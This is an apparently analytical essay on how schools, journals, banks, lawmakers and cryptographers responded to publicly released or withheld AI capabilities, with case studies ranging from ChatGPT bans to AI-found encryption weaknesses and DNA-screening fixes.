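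The same trend can give slow defenders earlier warning than withholding can. In November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI already estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. That estimate was too slow, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster one from February. But a hospital that had believed even the slow forecast would have started replacing its old systems well before any developer had a model to withhold. It would also have known what to do first, because isolating old machines and keeping offline backups help against nearly any intruder, whichever model they use.

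Hospitals had little reason to act on a graph of test scores, though, and most could not have acted quickly anyway. A safety specialist told The Next Web that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. A few months between a closed model and its open equivalent therefore give hospitals time mainly for emergency measures, and slower work has to be under way before that period begins.

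## How fast schools, publishers, banks and lawmakers adapted after public releases

Advocates of public release expect institutions that ignore forecasts to act once their own pupils, customers and voters have the technology. Between August 2022 and January 2023, companies released an image generator (Stable Diffusion), a chatbot (ChatGPT) and a voice-cloning service (ElevenLabs) to the public. There are now about four years of records of how schools, journals, banks and legislatures responded.

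A ban or a public statement is a reaction, but not adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it. A school that blocks ChatGPT may reduce cheating for a while by reducing use. It has adapted if its pupils use ChatGPT as much as before without learning less, perhaps because teachers have changed the work they set. The records contain exact dates for many reactions but few measurements of harm.

### Schools

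OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the US, banned it in December. New York City, the largest, blocked it in January, but only on school devices and networks, so a pupil with a phone could still use it to write an essay at home. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

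The bans are good evidence that release gets an institution's attention. In November 2021, OpenAI began letting almost anyone sign up for GPT-3, an earlier model that could also write a passable essay, but schools showed little interest. When a free chatbot came out a year later and pupils started using it, the largest districts acted within weeks.

Written policies took much longer. In autumn 2023, a year after the release, a RAND survey of 231 US districts found that only 5% had a policy on AI for students and another 31% were developing one, according to CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI*. Teacher training then spread fairly quickly. The share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later, and districts' plans would bring it to nearly three quarters by autumn 2025 (Education Week, 2025).

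A district can truthfully report that it has trained teachers when it has trained only some of them, so surveys of teachers are a useful check. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) describes a national survey in which 82% of teachers had received no formal guidance on using AI in their own work, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. About half (48%) had received informal guidance. Some teachers may not want more guidance. In another survey from early 2026, Education Week (2026) asked 651 teachers how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, and 37% answered "slightly" or "not at all".

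By autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to RAND data reported by K-12 Dive. ChatGPT became available to both groups on the same day, so the release date cannot explain the gap. Differences in money and staff seem a likelier reason, though pupils in richer districts may also have used ChatGPT more. If so, poorer districts needed help more than extra time with the technology.

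Both cities restricted AI again in September 2026. New York's one-year pause covers about 600,000 children, or two thirds of the district's pupils, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). High schools may use AI for a few purposes, such as teaching pupils about the technology, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Los Angeles barred its roughly 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on school devices for the year while a committee works on recommendations, according to News From The States.

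These restrictions came after almost four years of experience, but parents and teachers seem to have prompted them more than research on learning did. Mills Rodrigo reports that in March New York had proposed a looser policy that would have let individual teachers decide on most uses, but withdrew it after a backlash. A coalition there had campaigned for a full moratorium. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors help pupils learn and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking.

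The new bans will also be harder to apply than the first ones. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that generative AI is now part of so many products that schools can hardly separate it out. Google puts an AI summary above its search results, and Los Angeles has simply told pupils not to interact with it. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University hopes the pause will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools. Developers make the same argument for withholding a model, but here the schools are trying to create the delay themselves, after the release.

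New York says it will assess the policy's effects (Education Week, 2026). Its pause ends at the eighth grade and most other districts have no ban, so researchers could follow pupils on either side of the cut-off, both in New York and in a city without a ban. But the coalition that campaigned for the moratorium complains that the policy has no measures for evaluating AI tools.

### Journals

Scientific publishers wrote rules sooner than schools did. In January 2023, *Nature* said that an AI tool could not be an author and that researchers must disclose using one, while *Science* banned AI-written text. *Science* lifted its ban that November and now allows such text with disclosure. During 2023, two bodies that set standards for many journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, also told journals to exclude AI from authorship and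 require disclosure.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether journals' rules on AI made a difference. They collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals and analysed more than 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy by January 2025, nearly always one that allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. They used statistical patterns in the wording to estimate how much of the text in each group of papers came from AI, and found that AI text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

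He and Bu compared journals that adopted AI policies with journals that didn't, a comparison mostly missing from the other cases. But their results don't show that journals with policies failed to adapt. Nearly all the policies that required disclosure permitted AI for writing and editing, so an author who used it to improve their English was following the rules. The method can't distinguish that author from one who had a chatbot invent the whole paper. He and Bu also didn't know when each policy began, so many may have been adopted too late to affect papers in the sample.

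Disclosure is a better test because the rules did require it. He and Bu could search the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 of them disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, when there were still about 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. About two thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, and roughly the same share of journals had such policies, so there is little sign that the rules increased disclosure.

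The figure of 76 is probably too low, because He and Bu counted disclosures in papers' methods and acknowledgements sections, and some journals ask for a separate statement before the references. But only a very large number of missed statements would close a gap of 40 to 1.

Invented references indicate harm more directly than AI use or disclosure does, because they mislead anyone who relies on them. ChatAI reports that a study in *The Lancet* checked 2.5 million biomedical papers and found fabricated references in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 by 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. This tenfold rise in about three years means that journals' rules did not contain the problem. AI use was also growing, so the risk from each AI-assisted paper may have risen much less, or even fallen. Judging whether journals had adapted would require measuring AI use and fabricated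 references in the same papers.

### Preprints

arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has volunteer moderators who check submissions. In January 2023, it told authors to report any significant use of AI text tools and not to list the tools as authors. Its restrictions on submissions came later and in several steps:

- In autumn 2025, it stopped accepting computer science reviews and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder notes that moderators had previously allowed these at their discretion.
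- In January 2026, it began requiring first-time authors to find an established author in their field to endorse them, according to Library Learning Space (2026).
- By July, it was threatening a one-year suspension for papers with unmistakable signs of unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist, as CERN Courier (2026) reported.
- On 1 October, it limited everyone to two submissions a month.

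*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the author cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and produced almost 9,000 support requests. They rose again in October, the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

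The October total doesn't prove that the cap failed, because a limit of two papers restrains only the most prolific authors. Submissions can still rise if more people send in one or two papers each. The workload and the share of worthless papers would be better measures of the cap's effect. But even if both fell, arXiv would have reduced harm by accepting fewer papers from people with AI tools, which is closer to a ban than to adaptation.

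Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap for a similar reason, arguing that arXiv has limited how much science enters the record to what volunteers have time to handle, just as AI tools let researchers honestly get results much faster. Avasthi concedes that arXiv faces a hard problem, since submissions in its AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. Researchers quoted by Grove in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* doubt that arXiv can enforce the suspension rule.

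SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, stopped taking most new papers about AI in November 2025 and used the pause to write a lasting policy, which it published the following March (Price, 2026, in *Repositories*). A temporary ban can therefore help an institution adapt if the institution uses the time to write new rules.

### Banks and cloned voices

Some banks verify telephone customers by comparing their voices with stored recordings. Before voice-cloning tools were common, HSBC UK (2021) credited its system with preventing £249 million of fraud in a year. Banks therefore had a reason beyond convenience to keep voice checks.

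In February 2023, within weeks of the ElevenLabs release, the journalist Joseph Cox publicly demonstrated the danger by using an AI copy of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. A reporter in Australia then got past a voice check on government accounts with an AI copy of their own voice, made from about four minutes of recorded speech, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*.

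Politicians responded quickly. On 4 May, Sherrod Brown, chair of the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, to ask how they were protecting customers, Vice reported. In a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2023), Brown and three other senators told the consumer finance regulator that the replies showed no "uniform and robust approach" to the threat.

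Banks changed more slowly. In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint to verify identity, which he called "a crazy thing to still be doing" (Fortune, 2025). In a survey of 125 executives that spring, reported in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, a third said their firms had suffered deepfake attacks and changed their procedures as a result. Another 47% were preparing, and 20% had no formal plan.

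These answers fit the idea that institutions learn from harm, since the executives said attacks had prompted the changes. But the survey combines the attack and the change in a single answer, so it can't show how many firms were attacked and changed nothing. It also has no data on whether losses fell afterwards.

Most of the banks and analysts that American Banker interviewed wanted to add checks to voice identification rather than abandon it. A customer might also have to give a PIN, while software looks for signs of a synthetic voice or unusual typing. This would count as adaptation if it worked, because criminals would gain less from the same cloning tools. Extra checks also help against thieves who don't use voice cloning, so some banks would probably have added them anyway.

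Suppliers of voice checks have moved in different directions. Amazon stopped selling its service to new customers in May 2025 and planned to end it a year later, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* points to reasons other than voice cloning, namely that call-centre voice checks were always a small market and that costs and privacy law put many businesses off. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* announced a new voice login for call centres, which it said would reduce fraud.

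Lloyds, the bank that Cox fooled, still offers a voice check. Its *Voice ID* page tells customers that because a voice is unique, "only you will be able to access your bank account information using your voice". The same page advises against the service for people who speak through a synthesiser, because some of those machines have the same voice. Customers enter their details before speaking, so the voice is not the only check, and the bank may have added unadvertised detection software. Security questions are not very secure either. Even so, the bank was giving customers an assurance that a public demonstration on its own system had disproved more than three years earlier.

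Criminals can also avoid the login. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that thieves using AI impersonation took €95 million from the bank Fideuram. Nothing suggests they attacked a voice check. A bank that fixes its telephone login still has to teach its staff to doubt messages that seem to come from people they know.

### Sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers had the longest warning of any of these institutions. In late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user began posting pornography with actresses' faces swapped in. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to cover fakes in July 2019, and some other states followed. Making a convincing face-swapped video still took some skill and many photographs of the victim, but the DeepNude app in 2019 and a widely used Telegram bot in 2020 let people make fake nude pictures from a single photograph with no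 skill. After the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, developers built many more cheap "undressing" apps, and pupils began using them on classmates.

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, 33 months after the release of Stable Diffusion. It immediately made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms had another year, until 45 months after the release, to set up a system for removing these images within 48 hours of a victim's valid request.

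The harm done by fake sexual images explains this law better than the public release of image generators does. One of its sponsors, Senator Ted Cruz, introduced the bill in June 2024 after hearing from the family of a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her and her friends. The family had spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had also spread widely on X that January. Image generators had been public for nearly two years by the time Cruz introduced the bill.

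A much larger test of the new law came in early 2026. From late December 2025, users of X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Existing laws had not deterred users from requesting these images, and platforms would not be required to remove them for another four months.

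The response was fast compared with the other cases. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in the second week of January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. X first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, then said it would stop them from undressing real people in images. The US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make such images. In February, the British government brought into force a law that made creating them a crime, which Parliament had passed eight months earlier.

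In Britain, Parliament already understood the danger and had written the law, but ministers left it unused until there was a scandal, so much of the delay was not due to ignorance. X's own change was a safeguard rather than adaptation, and X could make it only because Grok was a hosted service.

### Elections

Texas and California passed laws on political deepfakes in 2019, before the public had good tools for making them. The best-known deepfakes at the time were demonstrations, such as a 2018 video in which the comedian Jordan Peele voiced a fake Barack Obama. Demonstrations were not the only influence, since a crudely slowed-down video of the politician Nancy Pelosi also caused alarm in 2019. But both states acted more than three years before anyone could clone a voice through ElevenLabs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that lawmakers act only after a tool is released.

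Most other states waited, but more than half had such a law by the end of 2025. The quickest official response followed an actual incident. On 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an old law against artificial voices in automated calls also covered AI clones. It could act quickly because it only had to interpret an existing law. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, said he had wanted to alert people to the danger. The commission fined him $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

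Courts can also overturn a law after it passes. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two more California laws on election deepfakes, one because it restricted free speech.

AI-made advertisements became common in the 2026 midterm elections anyway. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count reported by Nieman Lab. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them had no disclosure of this.

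That national figure is disappointing for anyone who expected open use to lead to open labelling, but it doesn't measure how often campaigns broke the law. Many state laws cover only deceptive pictures of real people shown close to an election, so a campaign that generates a picture of a crowd or a sunset usually doesn't have to label it. Comparing labelling in states with and without a disclosure law would be much more informative. Labels may not achieve much anyway, since many viewers in the deepfake experiments kept relying on videos they knew were fake.

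The EU has relied more heavily on transparency. In *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, Jakimenko (2026) criticizes the EU's AI Act for lacking rules on verifying identity. A labelling rule would do little to fix this, because a criminal who clones a customer's voice won't label the call as AI-generated.

### Release, harm or a trend already under way

The table sets out how long each institution took. Months run from the public release to the first lasting measure.

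| Release and institution | First response | First lasting measure | Months | Evidence on effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, US schools | Los Angeles ban, December 2022 | Almost half of districts had trained teachers, autumn 2024 | About 23 | Surveys count training, not learning |
| ChatGPT, journals | Rules on authorship, January 2023 | Shared standards, 2023 | 13 at most | No difference in the growth of AI text |
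| ChatGPT, arXiv | Rules on authorship and disclosure, January 2023 | Limits on reviews and opinion papers, autumn 2025 | About 35 | Submissions still rising |
| ElevenLabs, banks | Senators' questions, May 2023 | A third of surveyed firms had changed procedures, spring 2025 | About 26 | Executives' own accounts |
| ElevenLabs, automated calls | Ruling on cloned voices, February 2024 | The same ruling | 13 | No before-and-after count |
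| Stable Diffusion, US Congress | Federal bill, June 2024 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 33 | Mass misuse of Grok seven months later |

These intervals depend heavily on the starting event and on which response counts as the lasting measure. Schools would look slower if the interval ended only when most teachers had formal guidance, which had not happened by May 2026. Congress would look even slower if its interval started with the face-swapped videos of 2017. arXiv would look as quick as the journals if its 2023 rules on authorship counted.

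Public release best explains the first school bans and journal rules, because both appeared within about two months of release, before anyone could have measured much harm. An attack or a victim seems to have prompted banks, federal lawmakers and the telephone regulator to act. arXiv is the clearest case of a change that was partly coming anyway. Its September submissions doubled between 2016 and 2024, so it would have needed more moderation eventually. But they doubled again in only two years, and Boboris attributes part of that increase to AI tools.

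None of these cases has a comparison group that never had the technology. ChatGPT reached every school and journal at once, so the useful comparisons are between institutions that responded and those that did not, or between richer and poorer ones. He and Bu's study and the comparison of rich and poor districts both suggest that knowing about a technology is a small part of adapting to it. Journals knew about ChatGPT and wrote rules for it, but authors ignored them. Poorer districts presumably also knew about it but could not afford the training.

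### Who pays while institutions learn

The harm during these intervals fell mostly on people other than those learning to respond. Girls and women suffered while Congress took 33 months to act on fake sexual images. Volunteer moderators did much of the extra work at arXiv. Banks have a better reason to hurry because they lose money when they reimburse fraud, but the senators warned in their letter to the regulator that customers often have no way to recover what scammers take.

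An account of how institutions learn from public releases has to include this harm as well as the improvements the institutions made. Nobody has measured the total harm. Surveys and complaints miss victims who never learn that an image exists or are too ashamed to report it, and a total in dollars would leave out most of what happened to the Texas schoolgirl.

Not every such image can be blamed on the decision to release Stable Diffusion, though. Other companies were building image generators, so withholding it would probably have postponed the harm rather than prevented it. The release also gave artists and many others a useful tool sooner. It should be faulted only for harm that a delay would have prevented, including any that lawmakers would have prevented by acting in the meantime.

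Lawmakers' record suggests they can't be relied on to prepare during a silent delay. Congress had known about sexual deepfakes since 2017 but passed its law only after victims' families campaigned for it, so delaying the technology silently would probably have delayed the law as well as the harm. Virginia, Texas and California passed deepfake laws in 2019, long before the release of Stable Diffusion or ElevenLabs, which suggests that some legislatures will act on early examples. If the other states had copied Virginia's law then, victims would at least have had a law to use when undressing apps became common.

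## Warnings and demonstrations without release in cryptography, biology and government

A developer can prepare society without releasing anything if institutions will act on a danger they have only seen or heard about, as three state legislatures did with deepfakes. The US government and several AI companies began a large test of this idea in late 2026, when they announced that AI had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld the details.

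### A week of warnings about encryption

Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. The most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built such a computer, but the US standards agency NIST has already published post-quantum standards meant to withstand one. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The new standards and a timetable for adopting them therefore existed before the public heard about the AI companies' findings.

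The companies had been talking to the government privately since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The timeline below draws mainly on *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

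| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned at the time |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies reported their progress to the US government | Nothing |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, reportedly paused cryptography research | Nothing |
| 16 November | Anthropic showed outside cryptographers its results on lattices | Nothing |
| 30 November | Anthropic published those results | The full method |
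| 2 December | The NSA called for faster migration, and eight technology companies backed it | That AI had found weaknesses in some current systems |
| 3 December | NIST promised a faster timetable, and bitcoin fell sharply | No names of affected systems |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement | Who had found the weaknesses, but not how |
| 6 December | Reuters reported Google's pause and rules the NSA had proposed | That officials wanted control over further research |

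On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration, in a release quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies described the findings as no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true because replacing cryptography takes years, and the NSA pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A document that must stay secret until 2040 is at risk today if someone can copy and store it.

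But few people outside the field would have worked that out, and the experts they turned to disagreed with one another. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their comments. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the findings affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that a widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They often call a system broken if any attack beats its claimed strength, even one that nobody could carry out in practice.

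A second government did support the basic claim. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). It remains unclear how serious the discovery is. VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) interprets the joint statement as suggesting that the companies were not close to completely breaking any modern system. Enough computing power could mean a month in one company's data centres or more than exists, and a bank would prepare very differently for the two.

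Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell almost 14% on 3 December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the price at under $51,000, the lowest since August 2024. Some of the fall may have been a sensible reaction rather than harm caused by a vague warning. Bitcoin has no management that can order an upgrade, so a real weakness in its signatures would hurt it more than it would hurt a bank. The rise in cybersecurity shares also suggests that investors expected companies to act. But by Saturday, a US official felt the need to assure Caputo and colleagues that people didn't have to hoard food.

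### The published finding and the withheld one

Anthropic's lattice results concern the new standards rather than the systems now in use. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the cryptography faster but may give attackers something to exploit. Anthropic's models found a quantum attack that exploits this extra regularity.

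Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before publication, and they assessed them on the day they came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. This is roughly

2^(c(log₂ n)²)

for some constant c. The best earlier attacks took a time closer to 2^(an), for another constant a. Doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent in an earlier attack, but in the new one raises it only from 64c to 81c, or by about 27%. Making the components larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

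NIST's current standards are still safe from this attack. They gain strength by adding components rather than raising n, which stays at 256, and at these sizes the new attack is far slower than the old ones. CIRG writes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. It expects the attack to improve, so it recommends choosing the highest security level that each use allows, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems that let operators replace an algorithm quickly. It also advises organisations to keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer operations.

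That last piece of advice was important because Anthropic had given people a reason on Monday to doubt the new standards in the long run, and the NSA told them on Wednesday to adopt those standards faster. A manager who read both headlines could reasonably have decided to wait. CIRG had the full results, so it could explain why waiting would be a mistake. Nobody outside the small group who knew the withheld findings could give similar advice about them.

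| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | Some post-quantum standards | Some systems in use, not named |
| Method | Public | Secret |
| Outside assessment | Published the same day | Short assurances from officials |
| Practical danger | None at present | Not immediate, but otherwise unclear |
| Advice | Continue migrating, and keep alternatives ready | Migrate sooner |

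The comparison only partly supports openness. Anthropic could safely publish the lattice attack because nobody can run it, but the same openness about an attack on current systems might help criminals. Defenders can also replace the old algorithms without knowing how the attack works, using new ones that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, do not share the weaknesses. In the terms of the earlier worked example, defenders need hardly more time with a warning than with the attack itself, so even a short delay is useful.

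Organisations with thousands of devices can't replace everything at once, so they do need to know which systems to replace first, and keeping that secret clearly harms them. The secrecy was also incomplete. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA has advised operators of national security systems to remove several cryptographic methods common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone has weakened them. According to Soghoian, the cryptography developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If he is right, skilled attackers know where to look, but a hospital that doesn't follow cryptographers' blogs still doesn't know what to fix.

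Keeping the attack method secret protects messages that an adversary has already recorded, which migrating to new encryption can't do. Those messages keep their old encryption after everyone has upgraded, so they stay private only until someone else finds the attack.

### A request to stop looking

Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one source says Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied, and the joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to require that it see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

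The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, argues against such a pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure of findings that endanger systems in use, since experts need time to assess them and prepare defences, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many skilled attackers have failed to break it, and that a mathematical discovery may not stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, an adversary may find the weakness first and keep it secret.

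Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption that lets people compute on data without decrypting it, so her company may benefit from more investment in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument in their statement, have an even more direct interest in avoiding restrictions, though these interests don't make the argument wrong.

It leaves one of the NSA's worries largely unanswered. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. A pause would leave Chinese researchers less to steal, but it can't stop them from making the same discovery themselves. Whether it helps therefore depends on whether theft or independent discovery is likely to be faster, and nobody has published evidence on that. American and Chinese models are only a few months apart, which suggests that a pause meant only to prevent theft would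 gain little time. Better security at the companies would address theft without stopping the research, and they say they have tightened it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a softer line than Goldwasser. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called encryption a special case and accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when". This would allow the research to continue, but it gives a lot of power to the NSA, which also reads other countries' messages. Soghoian would rather NIST spoke for the government, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. An agency that sees every new attack first could warn the public about it or secretly use it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

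### Early signs in migration

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems done sooner. Reuters reports that Google and Mozilla are also speeding up. NIST is reviewing its standards and has promised to retire the vulnerable ones sooner than planned, according to Soghoian.

These commitments came within days, much faster than most responses to public releases of chatbots and voice cloning. But they are promises by organisations with large security teams, and the two companies that set firm dates know the withheld details. Nobody yet knows whether the warning will speed up migration at a bank, a hospital or a maker of industrial equipment.

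The warning's effect will be difficult to measure even later, because migration was already under way. NSA's *News & Highlights* records new post-quantum measures for national security systems on 1 October, two months before the public warning. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that these systems also faced an existing deadline of 1 January. A jump in migration early in 2027 could therefore come from the warning or the deadline. A better test would compare migration before and after December in organisations with no deadline, or compare the methods on the NSA's list with similar ones that it left out.

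Faster migration could also do harm. Soghoian fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A botched upgrade can take down a service, just as an attack can. Only people who knew about the private reports could use the months before the public warning to plan. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, so the public might have waited longer.

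### Sixteen years of silence

In 1974, an IBM team discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that banks and the US government used for decades. The NSA also knew about the method and kept it secret. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, described the discovery twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

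The attacker has a system encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences appear more often than they would in a perfect cipher, where all would be about equally likely, and this pattern gradually reveals the key. IBM's designers chose the cipher's substitution tables to make such patterns rare. After talking to the NSA, they kept their reasons secret, because anyone who understood the tables could have worked out the attack, which was effective against many other ciphers. Coppersmith writes that if IBM had published the attack, the US would have lost its advantage over other countries in cryptography.

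The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the method independently and published it in 1990. Their work showed how well IBM had prepared DES against it. Their best attack on full DES needed 2^47 chosen messages, which is about 1,100 terabytes of data at 8 bytes each, and an attacker could not realistically persuade a bank to encrypt that much. But the method broke FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese company NTT had introduced in 1987, within minutes on a personal computer.

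So secrecy protected DES users, whose cipher already included the defence, and preserved whatever ability the NSA had to read weaker ciphers. It did not help the people who designed or bought those weaker ciphers. NTT's engineers could not defend FEAL against an attack they had never heard of, and customers had no reason to avoid the cipher. Secrecy also damaged trust in DES. Outsiders knew that the NSA had influenced the design but did not know why its tables had been chosen, so some suspected a back door until Biham and Shamir showed that the tables made the cipher stronger.

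A lag of sixteen years is very long compared with the few months that separate AI companies today, and it isn't typical even of cryptography. Clifford Cocks, at the British agency GCHQ, worked out a version of RSA in 1973, and three academics reinvented it only four years later. Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, each found weaknesses in recent months, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. AI may well shorten such lags further, since several companies are building models that are good at the same kind of mathematics.

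The 2026 case is better for defenders in one important way. In the 1970s, the NSA told nobody outside IBM that other ciphers were in danger, but in 2026 it warned the public while keeping the method private. In 1977, it could similarly have told designers to test their substitution tables without revealing everything, though even that hint might have helped Biham and Shamir discover differential cryptanalysis sooner.

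### Fixing DNA screening before publication

The closest example to coordinated disclosure for software comes from biology and involves the programs that screen DNA orders. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, led from Microsoft, found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some of these programs missed. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

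The team privately told the makers of the screening programs about the problem, and the makers tested and installed improvements before the paper came out. The updated programs caught most of the designs that seemed likely to work, though not all. The researchers then published their general findings but gave the sensitive data and methods to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that reviews requests to use them. This lets other scientists check or extend the work without the details being public.

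This meets the test for the claim about delay, because defenders made specific repairs while the work was secret. The project began in 2023 and the paper appeared in October 2025, so they had far longer than the 90 days usual for software flaws. A small number of recipients could fix most of the problem by changing code. But the fixes protect only those who use the updated programs, and DNA companies in many countries have no legal duty to screen orders.

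The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 went much less smoothly. Research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread between mammals through the air. Fouchier described the result at a conference in September 2011, and the groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, a US advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

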